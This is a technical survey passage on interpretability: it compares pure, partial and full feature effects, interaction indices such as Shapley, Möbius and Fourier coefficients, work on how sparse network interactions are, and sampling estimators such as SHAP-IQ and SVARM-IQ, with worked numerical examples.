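For the function $x_1 + x_2 + x_3 + x_1x_2 + x_1x_2x_3$ at the input (1, 1, 1) and a baseline of zero, the pure effect of $x_1$ is 1, the partial effect is 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 = 11/6, and the full effect is 3.

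| Interactions | Fixed baseline | Marginal distribution | Conditional distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignored | ArchAttribute | Partial dependence | M-plot |
| Shared out | Baseline SHAP | KernelSHAP | Conditional SHAP |
| Included whole | Occlusion | Permutation importance | Conditional permutation importance |

The height of a partial dependence curve at a feature's value, minus the model's average output, is that feature's marginal main effect. An M-plot is computed the same way, but averages only over cases that have that value. ArchAttribute scores groups of features, so it leaves out only interactions between a group and the remaining features.

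Permutation importance shuffles one column of the data and measures how much the model's error rises. It explains performance over a dataset instead of a single prediction, so the value function is the negative of the average error. The two don't match exactly, because the value function averages the model's output over the replacement values before computing the error. If the target is a single feature with variance 1 and the model predicts it perfectly, shuffling that feature raises the squared error to 2, while the error in the value function rises only to 1.

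A feature's score can change sign depending on whether it measures the pure, partial or full effect. Fumagalli and colleagues gave a sentiment model the sentence "The acting was bad, but the movie enjoyable". The word "but" had a negative pure effect, while its partial and full effects were positive because it interacts positively with both "bad" and "enjoyable".

Gevaert and Saeys (2024), in *Unifying Attribution-Based Explanations Using Functional Decomposition*, give a similar account, in which a method is defined by three choices: the behaviour to explain, the way to remove features, and the weights that combine the results. They also prove that every way of writing a function as a sum of terms that each depend on a subset of the features corresponds to some rule for removing features. Their account includes methods that remove a feature by retraining the model without it. Scores from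 these methods describe the learning algorithm, because a retrained model can make up for the missing feature with others. LIME also fits their account when the input is a table, but it may not fit for images, where its features are image segments whose number and position vary from picture to picture.

### One product, six decompositions

The pair effect of $f = x_1x_2$ at the input (1, 1) depends on the replacement rule. It is 1 with a baseline of zero and 1/4 when the features are independent coin flips. A fixed baseline of (1/2, 1/2) gives the same numbers as the coin flips, although neither feature ever has the value 1/2.

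The last three rows of the table use the earlier case in which the two features agree 80% of the time.

| Reference | Constant | Each main effect | Pair effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Baseline (1, 1) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Independent coin flips | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| 80% agreement, marginal | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| 80% agreement, conditional | 0.4 | 0.4 | −0.2 |
| 80% agreement, Hooker's generalised ANOVA | 0.4 | 0.25 | 0.1 |

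Every row sums to the output of 1, but the pair effect ranges from 1 to −0.2. The conditional value is negative because learning that one feature is 1 makes the other likely to be 1, so the second feature adds less than the first. A "pure interaction" is therefore defined only relative to a reference, which any report of one needs to include.

The Shapley value can be the same under two choices of reference that give different pure and full effects. With 80% agreement between the two features, the pure, partial and full effects of $x_1$ are 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5 under marginal masking and 0.4, 0.3 and 0.2 under conditional masking. The Shapley value is 0.3 in both cases because the two features are interchangeable and split the same total of 0.6 equally.

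### n-Shapley values and additive models

A generalised additive model (GAM) is a sum of curves, one for each feature, and a GAM of order $n$ also allows terms for groups of up to $n$ features. Bordt and von Luxburg (2022), in *From Shapley Values to Generalized Additive Models and back*, connect these models to Shapley values through a series of explanations called n-Shapley values. The series starts with the Shapley values at $n = 1$. Each step adds scores for groups of size $n$, which are their Shapley interaction indices $I^{\mathrm{Sh}}$, and corrects the scores of smaller groups:

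$$\Phi^n_S = \Phi^{n-1}_S + B_{n-|S|} \sum_{\substack{K \subseteq N \setminus S \\ |K| = n-|S|}} I^{\mathrm{Sh}}(S \cup K) \quad \text{for } |S| < n$$

The constants $B_1 = -1/2$, $B_2 = 1/6$, $B_3 = 0$ and so on are the Bernoulli numbers. They keep the total equal to the prediction at every step. For "never fails to disappoint", using the made-up outputs from earlier, the scores change as follows.

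| $n$ | never | fails | disappoint | Each pair | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −2/3 | −2/3 | −5/3 | – | – |
| 2 | +5/6 | +5/6 | −1/6 | −3/2 | – |
| 3 | −1 | −1 | −2 | +4 | −11 |

At $n = 2$, "never" gets −2/3 minus half the sum of its two pair scores, or −2/3 + 3/2 = 5/6. The last row contains the Möbius coefficients. Bordt and von Luxburg prove that the series always ends there, and that the final scores, taken over all inputs, express the model as a GAM with interactions of every order. This requires only that the value function return the model's output when all features are present and depend only on the features in the coalition.

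Conversely, every functional decomposition has its own value function. Hooker's decomposition of the product, for instance, corresponds to a value function that returns 0.4 + 0.25 = 0.65 when only one feature is kept, while marginal masking returns 0.5 and conditional masking returns 0.8.

Their main result is that, for a GAM of order $n$ with marginal masking, the n-Shapley values, Shapley-Taylor and Faith-Shap give identical scores when computed up to order $n$, and these scores are the terms of the model's decomposition. Marginal masking averages each term of the model separately, which can't create terms with more features. For example, averaging a function of two features over one of them leaves a function of the other. The indices can therefore disagree only when the model contains interactions above the order of the explanation. For conditional masking, the result requires independent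 features.

Bordt and von Luxburg tested the simplest case by training a GAM without interactions on travel data, and found that one feature's KernelSHAP scores lay almost exactly on the curve the GAM had learned for it. They also measured the average order of the terms in several kinds of classifier, weighting each term by its size. A nearest-neighbour classifier, which labels a case according to the most similar known cases, tended to have a very high average order and lower accuracy than the GAM without interactions. A model with heavy interaction in its decomposition is therefore not necessarily accurate, nor is it always hard to explain, since a user of a nearest-neighbour classifier can look at the neighbours.

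Marginal and conditional masking also introduce estimation error, because they require averages over data. Bordt and von Luxburg tested this on checkerboard functions, whose only nonconstant term involves all the features that define the board. With up to a million samples per average, they precisely measured an interaction among three features. They could detect one among seven features but not measure it precisely. Small samples also produced lower-order effects that the function does not contain. A seventh-order coefficient adds and subtracts 128 estimated averages, so many errors can accumulate.

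### Correlated features

Marginal and conditional masking fail in different ways when features depend on each other. Suppose two features always have the same value, 0 or 1 with equal probability. The models $x_1x_2$, $x_1$ and $(x_1+x_2)/2$ then give identical outputs on all real data. At the input (1, 1), each model has a constant of 1/2 and the following effects.

| Model | Marginal: $x_1$, $x_2$, pair | Conditional: $x_1$, $x_2$, pair |
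|---|---|---|
| $x_1x_2$ | 0, 0, 1/2 | 1/2, 1/2, −1/2 |
| $x_1$ | 1/2, 0, 0 | 1/2, 1/2, −1/2 |
| $(x_1+x_2)/2$ | 1/4, 1/4, 0 | 1/2, 1/2, −1/2 |

Marginal masking correctly distinguishes the three models, but only by running them on (0, 1) and (1, 0), which never occur. Hooker weakened his condition because of this off-distribution problem, and an interaction found on such inputs may not influence any real prediction. A fixed baseline has the same problem whenever it creates unrealistic combinations. Conditional masking avoids unrealistic inputs, but it gives all three models the same explanation. It assigns credit to $x_2$ in a model that doesn't use it and reports an interaction in two models that have none.

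Gevaert and Saeys show that an unused feature can receive credit even when it is not perfectly correlated with a used one. In their example, the model outputs $x_1$, and the features $x_1$ and $x_2$ are normally distributed with mean 0, variance 1 and correlation $\sigma$. At the input (0, 1), conditional masking gives the unused $x_2$ a Shapley value of $\sigma/2$. (They print $-\sigma/2$, which is the score of $x_1$.) The Shapley value still satisfies its dummy axiom, because $x_2$ carries information about $x_1$ and so changes the value function.

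Whether this is a mistake depends on the purpose. An auditor checking whether a lending model's decisions can be predicted from ethnicity may want a nonzero score for ethnicity even if the model uses only postcodes, while an engineer checking which inputs the model uses would want a score of zero.

Strong correlation also widens the gap between pure and full effects. Fumagalli and colleagues tested a model that used three of four features, all with pairwise correlations of 0.9. Under conditional masking, the pure effects of all four features were equally high, because each feature strongly predicts the others. The full effects were small, because the remaining features can compensate when any one is removed.

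Accumulated local effects (ALE) avoid both problems when describing one feature's average effect. According to Herbinger and colleagues, ALE measures how the output changes when the feature moves slightly, averages this over cases with similar values, and adds up the changes along the feature's range. For $x_1 + x_2$ with the correlated features above, the ALE curve of $x_1$ has a slope of 1, as in the model, while the M-plot has a slope of $1 + \sigma$.

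Hooker's generalised decomposition is another way to deal with dependent features, and Ferrere and colleagues compute it exactly for categorical features. But they prove that it is unique only if every combination of feature values has a positive probability. When two binary features are always equal, there are only two distinct inputs, and a constant plus one main effect reproduces any function of them. Whether to assign that effect to $x_1$ or to $x_2$ is arbitrary. If two binary features are never both 1, a constant and two main effects reproduce any function on the three remaining inputs, so we can't tell from the data whether the model has an interaction.

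Their algorithm settles such cases by preferring simple terms. It goes through the possible terms in order, starting with single features, and keeps a term only if the terms already chosen cannot reproduce it on the observed data. It stops when it can reproduce every output or reaches a limit set by the user. On a dataset of 8,124 mushrooms with 22 features, the algorithm took 0.3 seconds to reproduce a classifier's output almost perfectly using main effects alone. There are about $10^{14}$ possible feature combinations, so this result describes the model on only a tiny fraction of them. The model may well contain interactions that main effects can imitate on the observed mushrooms.

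By contrast, main effects explained 0.3% of the variance in a model's output on poker hands, as expected, since a card's value depends on the other cards. They explained 54% on black-and-white images of digits. Raising the limit to 10,000 terms and searching for interactions only among neighbouring pixels increased the explained variance to 86% and took 15 minutes.

### GRANITE: regions where the methods agree

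If interactions and dependence between features cause the methods to differ, the methods should agree more closely in parts of the data where both are weak. *GRANITE* (Herbinger, Laberge and colleagues, 2026) proves a version of this. With the same masking rule, the pure, partial and full effects of a feature differ by a weighted sum of its interactions. Marginal and conditional scores that treat interactions the same way differ only because the two distributions differ.

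One example is the model $3x_1x_2 + x_3 + 2x_4$, where $x_2$ and $x_3$ are each 1 or −1 with equal probability, and $x_4$ is normally distributed with mean $x_3$ and variance 1. Under marginal masking, the pure effect of $x_1$ is 0 and its full effect is $3x_1x_2$. If we split the data by the value of $x_2$, both effects are $3x_1$ in one half and $-3x_1$ in the other. The marginal main effect of $x_4$ is $2x_4$, while the conditional one also contains the expected value of $x_3$ given $x_4$. Splitting by $x_3$ makes the two effects equal, because $x_3$ is constant within each half.

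GRANITE looks for such splits with a decision tree. At each step, it tries up to a fixed number of cut points on every feature, recomputes the explanations on both sides of each cut, and chooses the cut that leaves the least total disagreement. It stops when the tree is deep enough or a region would become too small, then removes splits that barely reduce the disagreement. The user can also set it to split only to remove interactions among three or more features. GRANITE generalises several older methods, including GADGET, which Herbinger and other colleagues introduced in 2023.

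In a model of hourly bicycle rentals, GRANITE separated working days from other days. Rentals peak at rush hour on working days and in the afternoon on other days, and a single partial dependence curve for the hour blends the two patterns. Tests on three kinds of model compared partial dependence with individual-case curves and M-plots, and permutation importance with its pure and conditional versions. On held-out data, 21% to 42% of the original disagreement between the methods remained after a single split, and 2% to 16% remained with trees of depth three, which have at most eight regions.

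These figures show that the regions generalise to new data, but GRANITE selects regions to reduce disagreement, so the figures are not evidence that the regional explanations are more useful. The interactions also remain. The interaction between hour and working day is now represented by the boundary between two regions instead of by a score, and a reader has to compare the regions to see it. Regions work well when an effect changes abruptly, as it does between working days and weekends. An effect that changes smoothly, such as the product of two continuous features, may need many regions.

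### Which method to use

A user might object that the account sorts methods but does not show which to use. Gevaert and Saeys call choosing a method an open problem, noting that measures of explanation quality differ on which method is best and that methods satisfying the same axioms can still contradict each other. They offer their own axioms, which concern the model instead of the value function, as descriptions of what a method guarantees, not as requirements for every method.

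Fumagalli and colleagues reply with four questions for the user:

- Does the explanation concern one prediction or the model's general behaviour?
- Does it concern single features, the joint effect of a group, or the interaction within a group?
- Should it reflect the distribution of the features not at all, partly or fully?
- Should it ignore higher-order interactions, share them out or include them whole?

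In the earlier spam filter example, a sender who wants to know whether deleting one word will get an email through needs that word's full effect, measured against a baseline that represents deletion. Someone dividing responsibility for the decision among the words needs each word's partial effect.

Functional decomposition gives a good reply to the complaint that users have no basis for choosing between conflicting scores, because many of those scores measure different things. Users still have other choices to make. A user who settles on a fixed baseline has to pick its value. At $x_1 = x_2 = 1$, for example, the pair effect of $x_1x_2$ is 1 with a baseline of 0 and 0 with a baseline of 1. A user who prefers conditional masking has to choose one of many methods for estimating the conditional distribution. A user who wants higher-order effects shared out among smaller sets of features has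 to choose between Shapley-Taylor, Faith-Shap and n-Shapley values, which can give different scores for the same value function once the explanation includes pairs.

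## Do trained networks compute through a few small interactions? 2021–2026

A prediction from 20 features can have more than a million terms in its functional decomposition, so explaining it with pairs and triples makes sense only if nearly all of those terms are close to zero. Quanshi Zhang's research group at Shanghai Jiao Tong University has argued since 2021 that this is generally true of well-trained neural networks. The group claims that, for any one input, a few Möbius coefficients reproduce the network's output however the input is masked, and that interactions among very many features rarely matter.

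### Counting the large coefficients

Ren, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Defining and Quantifying the Emergence of Sparse Concepts in DNNs*, call a combination of inputs an interactive concept if its effect vanishes when any one of the inputs is masked, and they measure this effect with the Möbius coefficient. For example, in "sit down and take it easy", a network may give such an effect to "take", "it" and "easy", which together mean "calm down". The experiments covered text and image classifiers, along with networks and decision-tree models trained on tabular data. In each case a few coefficients were large and most were near zero, and 10 to 100 were usually enough to approximate the output on masked inputs.

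The full set of $2^n$ Möbius coefficients reproduces every masked output of any function, even a table of random numbers, so the only finding about networks is that few of the coefficients are large. For a network trained on census data, the paper reports an average squared error of 55.6 for Shapley values, 34.7 for Shapley-Taylor scores up to order two, and about $10^{-11}$ for the Möbius coefficients. Because the Möbius coefficients fit any function exactly, their error is only rounding error, and the other methods had far fewer scores.

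The count also depends on the baseline. Suppose a model multiplies ten features, and all ten are 1. With a baseline of 0, only the group of all ten has a nonzero coefficient. With a baseline of 1/2, all 1,023 groups have a coefficient of 1/1,024. Ren, Li and colleagues search for baseline values, close to each feature's average, that leave fewer large coefficients. This shortens the explanation without changing the network.

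Other papers from the group looked for evidence that the large coefficients are meaningful. *Does a Neural Network Really Encode Symbolic Concepts?* (2023) counts a coefficient as large if it exceeds 5% of the largest one, and finds about 20 to 80 per input. Inputs from the same category share many of these large coefficients. In a network that classifies 3D shapes, for example, the combination of a motorbike's light and front wheel usually raised the score, while its front wheel, back frame and middle frame together usually lowered it. This is stronger evidence than a low count, because accidental patterns would not keep recurring with the same sign. *Can the Inference Logic of Large Language Models be Disentangled* (2023) applies the approach to a large language model. Adding more coefficients usually brought the summary closer to the model's outputs on masked sentences.

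Agreement between networks was weaker, and two networks trained on the same data can have quite different lists of concepts. Ren, Li and colleagues trained pairs of networks that differed only in their random starting weights and compared their coefficients on a scale from 0 to 1. Five-layer networks, with or without skip connections, scored between 0.25 and 0.40 on three tabular datasets. Adversarial training, which uses inputs altered to mislead the network, raised the scores to between 0.45 and 0.63 and also made the coefficients sparser. The scale ignores the coefficients' signs, so it may overstate the agreement.

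### The proof and its conditions

Ren, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *Where We Have Arrived in Proving the Emergence of Sparse Interaction Primitives*, set out to prove that large coefficients must be few. Let $\bar u^{(m)}$ be the average output over all coalitions of $m$ features, minus the output with everything masked. The proof needs three conditions:

- Groups of more than $M$ features have no effect.
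- The average $\bar u^{(m)}$ never falls as $m$ grows.
- Masking does not lower the average too sharply: $\bar u^{(m')} \ge (m'/m)^p\, \bar u^{(m)}$ for $m' \le m$ and some constant $p$.

In the simplest case, only single features and pairs have effects, so the full output is the sum of the single effects, which total $n\bar u^{(1)}$, and the pair effects. The full output is at least $\bar u^{(1)}$ by the second condition and at most $n^p\bar u^{(1)}$ by the third. The pair effects therefore add up to something between $-(n-1)\bar u^{(1)}$ and $(n^p-n)\bar u^{(1)}$. For ten features and $p = 1.5$, the upper limit is about $21.6\,\bar u^{(1)}$. If all the pair effects have the same sign, at most 21 of the 45 pairs can have an effect as large as $\bar u^{(1)}$.

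Pair effects can also cancel, so the general theorem includes the ratio $\eta^{(k)}$ of the sum of all order-$k$ coefficients to the sum of their absolute values. If $A^{(k)}$ is the sum of the order-$k$ coefficients and $\tau$ is the size at which a coefficient counts as large, the number of large coefficients satisfies

$$R^{(k)} \le \frac{|A^{(k)}|}{\tau\,|\eta^{(k)}|}$$

and $A^{(k)}$ grows roughly as $n^p$. Ren, Gao and colleagues checked the conditions on three language models, using 1,000 sentences with ten words selected from each. The constant $p$ was mostly between 0.9 and 1.5.

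| | OPT-1.3B | LLaMA-7B | Aquila-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentences that meet the second condition | 89.9% | 84.5% | 87.5% |
| Average number of large coefficients, out of 1,024 | 29 | 51 | 30 |
| Average upper bound from the theorem | 198 | 293 | 184 |

The sentences that failed the second condition had more large coefficients, 43 to 80 on average, but these were still only a small fraction of the total.

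The measured counts support the claim better than the theorem does. In this test $M$ was 9, so the first condition ruled out only the group of all ten words. The theorem limits the number of large coefficients but not the sum of the others. With 30 coefficients above the 5% threshold, the other 994 could in principle add up to almost 50 times the largest one. The summary works in practice because the small coefficients shrink quickly, which was observed but not proved. The bound also becomes loose when positive and negative coefficients nearly cancel.

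Ren, Gao and colleagues also list cases where the coefficients are not sparse. One is random noise in the outputs, because a coefficient of order $k$ adds and subtracts $2^k$ outputs and so has $2^k$ times the noise variance of a single output. Another is a network that recognises sky from any one of many blue patches, because an OR of many features expands into a huge number of Möbius coefficients. Periodic functions and tasks such as deciding whether a sequence contains an odd number of 1s also produce a huge number of coefficients.

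### Tracking interactions through fine-tuning

In *Reconciling Contradictory Views on the Effectiveness of SFT in LLMs*, Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) use interactions to study why supervised fine-tuning, which continues a model's training on examples of a particular task, sometimes harms large language models. They also include OR interactions, which count as present if any member of the group is kept. In one example, the words "laws", "of" and "motion" together raise the score for generating "acceleration" by 0.41.

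Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned models of 3 to 8 billion parameters in seven combinations of model and dataset, and sorted the interactions into those that fine-tuning removed, preserved or added. During roughly the first 1,000 steps, the models lost many high-order interactions whose positive and negative effects nearly cancelled. New high-order interactions then accumulated as the gap between training and test error widened. The preserved interactions were mostly of low order, and in most cases more than half of them, weighted by strength, also appeared in a second model with a different architecture. They conclude that fine-tuning mainly removes noise, then starts to overfit, and that developers could use the turning point to decide when to stop.

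The timing is useful evidence, but cancellation is a poor test of noise. For "never fails to disappoint", with the invented outputs used earlier, the Möbius coefficients add up to −3 and their absolute values to 27, so only 11% of their strength remains after cancellation. Yet every coefficient is needed to describe how the phrase works. High-order coefficients also magnify small irregularities in the outputs, so their rise and fall may reflect how smoothly the output responds to masking rather than which phrases the model has learned. Test error already shows when overfitting begins, so a developer would need another reason to compute interactions, especially since the computation needed to find them exactly doubles with every added word.

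### The Fourier basis

Möbius coefficients are weights on AND functions. The Fourier transform writes the same value function as a weighted sum of parity functions:

$$v(S) = \sum_{T \subseteq N} (-1)^{|S \cap T|}\,F(T), \qquad F(T) = \frac{1}{2^n}\sum_{S \subseteq N} (-1)^{|S \cap T|}\,v(S)$$

The factor $(-1)^{|S\cap T|}$ is 1 if the coalition $S$ keeps an even number of the features in $T$, and −1 if it keeps an odd number. The Fourier coefficient $F(T)$ is the average of $v(S)$ times this factor over all coalitions. If each feature is kept or masked independently with probability 1/2, the Fourier terms are the terms of the functional ANOVA, so their variances sum to the variance of $v$. $F(T)$ also equals the Banzhaf interaction index of $T$ multiplied by $(-1/2)^{|T|}$.

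Whether a function has few coefficients depends on the basis. The table shows the nonzero coefficients of three functions of three features, including the Fourier constant.

| Function | Möbius coefficients | Fourier coefficients |
|---|---|---|
| AND (all three present) | 1: the triple has +1 | 8: each is +1/8 or −1/8 |
| XOR (an odd number present) | 7: singles +1, pairs −2, triple +4 | 2: constant +1/2, triple −1/2 |
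| OR (at least one present) | 7: singles +1, pairs −1, triple +1 | 8: constant 7/8, all others −1/8 |

With ten features, the AND has one Möbius coefficient and 1,024 Fourier coefficients, while the XOR has 1,023 Möbius coefficients and two Fourier coefficients. The three-way OR is dense in both bases but is a single term in the AND-OR description that Zhang and colleagues use. A description that allows more kinds of terms usually needs fewer of them, so it can make the same network look sparser.

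The highest order present is the same in the Möbius and Fourier bases, since a Möbius coefficient of order $k$ contributes only to the Fourier coefficients of the $2^k$ subsets of its features. Interactions that are all small in one basis are therefore small in the other, but their number may differ. The difference in number is modest when all the interactions are small. For example, thirty pairwise ANDs produce at most 91 Fourier coefficients.

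Fourier coefficients are less sensitive to noise than Möbius coefficients. If each output has independent noise with standard deviation $\sigma$, the noise in the Möbius coefficient of a ten-feature group has standard deviation $32\sigma$, compared with $\sigma/32$ for a Fourier coefficient computed from all 1,024 outputs. Kang and colleagues chose the Fourier basis for SPEX because an earlier search method based on Möbius coefficients had failed because of noise.

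### Two hundred coefficients and their subsets

In *ProxySPEX*, Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) found sparse Fourier coefficients for much longer inputs than the ten-word sentences above. They fitted decision trees to a model's outputs on masked film reviews of 256 to 512 words and masked image-caption pairs with 60 to 85 patches and words, then extracted the trees' Fourier coefficients. About 200 of these coefficients predicted the outputs as well as the full set.

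They also found that strong interactions tend to contain strong smaller ones, and measured this with the direct subset rate. For each group of features with one of the $k$ largest Fourier coefficients, we remove one feature at a time and record the fraction of the resulting subsets that are also among the top $k$. The rate is the average of these fractions. Suppose the top four are the constant, {1}, {2} and {1, 3}. The constant counts as 1 by convention. Removing the only feature from {1} or {2} leaves the constant, so each scores 1. Removing 3 from {1, 3} leaves {1}, which is in the top four, but removing 1 leaves {3}, which is not, so the pair scores 1/2. The rate is (1 + 1 + 1 + 1/2)/4 = 7/8.

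On 20 samples from the two tasks, the rate stayed above 80% for every value of $k$ tested. However, the rate can be high even when the interactions score poorly. In the example, the only interaction scores 1/2, and the rate is high because the constant and the single features score 1. A list of the constant and nine single features would have a rate of 1 without containing any interactions. The rate also depends on the basis. A three-way AND has a rate of 1 in the Fourier basis because all its subsets have equally large coefficients, but its one Möbius coefficient has no strong subsets. A three-way XOR has a Fourier rate of 1/2. The high rates are therefore good evidence against parity-like behaviour, and we would expect them from a model that responds to ordinary phrases.

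As with Faith-Banzhaf, a good fit on random masks is little evidence of a good fit on nearly complete inputs. A random mask of a 400-word review almost always keeps between 170 and 230 words, so an effect that requires 20 particular words would barely change the measured fit, even if it determined the prediction on the full review.

### Evidence against small interactions

Deng, Ren and colleagues (2021), in *Discovering and Explaining the Representation Bottleneck of DNNs*, found that networks readily learn very simple and very complex interactions but usually fail to learn those in between. This seems to contradict the finding, also from Zhang's group, that high orders hardly matter, but Deng and colleagues define order differently. They average the discrete derivative of a pair of features over coalitions that contain a given number of other features, and call that number the order.

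If a network had only single effects and pair effects, a pair's derivative would be the same in every coalition, and its strength would not depend on this kind of order. The finding is evidence against describing networks with pairs alone. It doesn't show how many larger groups matter, because a few large ANDs could produce strong effects at high orders. Averaging may also explain part of the pattern. With ten features, one coalition contains none of the other eight, but 70 contain exactly four, so effects with different signs cancel most at middle orders. Deng and colleagues prove a reason for the pattern and propose changes to training that favour or discourage particular orders, which suggests that developers can alter it. *The Interaction Bottleneck of Deep Neural Networks* (2025) continues this work by relating the complexity of the interactions a network learns to the network's overall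 performance.

Some tasks require high-order interactions in any network. To decide whether the number of 1s in a sequence is odd, a model has to use every position, because changing any one reverses the answer. In the Fourier basis this function has one coefficient besides the constant, and it involves every feature, so the network's interactions are few but not small. Film reviews are not like this, but checking a long calculation could be, since one wrong digit changes the result.

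*Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations* (Ma, Mei and Sala, 2026) measures what small interactions between features inside a language model leave unexplained. The features come from sparse autoencoders, which rewrite a layer's activity as a combination of many learned features, few of them active at once. For each prompt, Ma, Mei and Sala removed various subsets of the 16 most active features and recorded a measure of behaviour, such as the model's preference for the correct verb form. The unexplained part, or residual, is the share of the variance in this measure that the best additive fit misses.

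Adding up single effects worked well across three models and six behaviours, with a median residual between 1.5% and 8.2% at the main layer. The residual was usually larger at earlier layers, where more computation follows. For prompts about facts in Mistral-7B, it fell from 27% at layer 8 to 5.5% at layer 24. Adding pairwise effects improved the predicted ranking of feature combinations in all 18 cases.

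The residual also depended on the choice of features. Ma and colleagues replaced the 16 learned directions with random rotations that span the same space and have the same total. The median residual was higher in every case, though sometimes only slightly. For verb agreement in Mistral-7B, it rose from 2.2% to 12%.

Additive prediction failed most clearly for combinations of 16 published "steering" directions, which users add to a model's activity to change its behaviour. On 1,400 exam questions, the additive fit left 64% of the variance in accuracy unexplained, and the pairwise fit left 39%. These figures include some error from fitting on a limited sample, so they are not exact measures of higher-order interaction. Still, the combined effect of several steering directions was much harder to predict than the effect of removing features that were already active.

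### A sparse summary or a sparse computation?

Ren, Li and colleagues claim that their graph of interactions "encodes the same logic" as the network. Their evidence supports a narrower statement, that a few coefficients summarise the network's outputs on masked copies of an input. Networks that compute the same outputs in different ways have identical coefficients. For example, $f_A$ is the network for "never fails" that illustrated NID, simplified for inputs of 0 and 1, and $f_B$ is a different network with the same outputs:

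$$f_A = 4\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+x_2-1) - x_1 - x_2$$
$$f_B = 4\,\mathrm{ReLU}(1-x_1-x_2) + 3x_1 + 3x_2 - 4$$

Both therefore have a coefficient of +4 for the pair. The ReLU unit in $f_A$ is active only when both words are present, so it detects the phrase. The unit in $f_B$ is active only when both words are missing, so nothing in $f_B$ detects the phrase. Masking cannot reveal this difference.

We can tell the two apart by switching off the ReLU unit, which removes the pair's coefficient in both. In $f_A$ the single coefficients stay at −1, but in $f_B$ they change from −1 to +3 and the output for the fully masked input changes from 0 to −4. To support a claim that a network computes through particular interactions, a researcher would have to find the part of the network responsible for an interaction, disable it, and show that this interaction disappears while the others stay the same.

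Other evidence would help without settling the question. A real component of the computation should have a similar effect in new texts that contain the same words, and should not disappear when the researcher changes the masking rule. In the translation experiment with Mahé, reversing an interaction around one sentence also reversed it in nearly all the others, which is evidence of this kind. Butler and colleagues claim only that their method finds which combinations of inputs matter. They leave how the model computes with them to mechanistic interpretability, the study of a network's internal workings.

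## What interaction scores cost to compute

Exact interaction scores need the model's output for every coalition of features. A ten-word sentence has only 1,024 masked versions, so the experiment that counted large coefficients in such sentences could run the model on all of them. At a hundredth of a second per run, the 1,048,576 coalitions of 20 features take about three hours, and 30 features would take 124 days. If masking draws replacement values from data, each $v(S)$ is an average over many runs, which multiplies the total number of runs again.

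Even if running the model took no time, a program would have to update and store a score for each of the 499,500 pairs and 166 million triples of features in a 1,000-feature input. The estimators below reduce the number of model runs, but not the number of scores.

### Permutation sampling

Permutation sampling draws random orders of the features. For the Shapley interaction index, it finds groups whose members are adjacent in each order and computes their discrete derivative at the coalition of features that come before them. In "never fails to disappoint", with the invented outputs used before, the order "disappoint, never, fails" gives the pair "never" and "fails" a derivative of −7, and "never, fails, disappoint" gives +4. The order "never, disappoint, fails" gives no value for this pair because another word separates its members. The exact index, −1.5, is the average over the orders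 in which the pair is adjacent. *SHAP-IQ* and Fumagalli and colleagues give a formula that averages over all orders and counts those in which the pair is not adjacent as zero, which would give −1 here.

The estimate is unbiased, meaning its average over many repetitions approaches the exact index. Single estimates vary because the derivative changes with the coalition, and halving the typical error takes four times as many orders. Each order also samples only interactions between adjacent features. With 14 features, that is 13 of the 91 pairs and 12 of the 364 triples, so each triple gets far fewer samples on average than each pair. With 1,000 features, updating each pair once on average takes about a million model runs.

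For the Shapley-Taylor index, each ordering of the features updates the score estimate for every pair, because a pair's derivative is taken only at the set of features that come before both members. But each derivative takes up to four model runs for a pair and eight for a triple, and few of these runs are shared between derivatives.

### Using every run for every group

*SHAP-IQ* avoids this waste by writing the index as a sum over all coalitions:

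$$I(S) = \sum_{T \subseteq N} \bigl[v(T) - v(\emptyset)\bigr]\,\gamma\bigl(|T|,\,|T \cap S|\bigr)$$

The weight $\gamma$ depends only on the size of the coalition and on how many members of $S$ it contains. For a pair, the weight is positive if the coalition contains both members or neither, and negative if it contains only one. Since $v(T)$ appears in the formula for every group, one model run updates all the scores. The method runs the model on all the very small and very large coalitions, because there are few of them. It samples coalitions of the sizes in between at random, divides each sampled term by the probability of drawing that coalition, and averages.

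This estimator is also unbiased, and it works for any index that is a weighted sum of discrete derivatives with known weights. That includes the Shapley interaction index, Shapley-Taylor and the highest-order scores of Faith-Shap. An analyst can use it to update only a few chosen pairs. Its estimates of Shapley-Taylor scores and n-Shapley values add up to the prediction whichever coalitions it samples.

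*SHAP-IQ* adds and subtracts whole model outputs, so the effects of single features add noise to its interaction scores. If a model only adds up word scores, these outputs cancel only on average, whereas permutation sampling returns exactly zero because every discrete derivative is zero.

The noise grows with the order of the interaction. A coalition of 7 out of 14 features can include both members of a given pair, neither, or either one alone, which makes four patterns. A triple has eight. Each pattern is therefore about half as common for a triple, and the estimator must weight each sampled output about twice as heavily. If it draws the coalition's size uniformly and then a coalition of that size, the multiplier for a coalition of 7 is at least 2.1 for single features, 4.3 for pairs and 9.3 for triples. The variance grows roughly with the square of the multiplier.

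In tests on 14-word film reviews and on photographs divided into 14 regions, *SHAP-IQ* was more accurate than permutation sampling. Dropping the sampled part and keeping only the small and large coalitions was often even more accurate. This version is biased, but the bias caused less error than the sampling noise had.

*SVARM-IQ* (Kolpaczki, Muschalik and colleagues, 2024) reduces the noise by sorting the sampled coalitions into strata. For a given pair, the coalitions in a stratum contain the same members of the pair and the same number of other features. The method averages the outputs in each stratum and combines the averages using the index's weights, so only variation within strata adds noise. Each coalition belongs to one stratum for every group of features, so each run still updates all the scores. The strata don't depend on the index, so the same runs can provide both the Shapley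 interaction index and Shapley-Taylor.

With 14 features, each pair has 52 strata and each triple has 96, so a triple's samples are spread more thinly. Kolpaczki and colleagues prove that the estimates are unbiased if every stratum has at least one sample, and they bound the variance. For the Shapley interaction index, the bound is

$$\mathrm{Var} \le \frac{c}{B} \sum_{\text{strata}} \sigma^2$$

where $B$ is the number of runs left for sampling, $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the outputs within a stratum, and $c$ is 2 for pairs and $n^2$ for triples. For 14 features, $c$ rises from 2 to 196. Part of this jump comes from a rougher proof, since the general argument would give 14 for pairs too.

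In one example, a photograph of two Labradors is divided into 16 patches, and computing exact scores takes 65,536 model runs. With 5,000 runs, stratified sampling gave estimates that looked almost the same as the exact scores, while permutation sampling gave visibly wrong ones. Stratified sampling also gave better estimates of the Shapley interaction index than *SHAP-IQ* across the language and image models tested.

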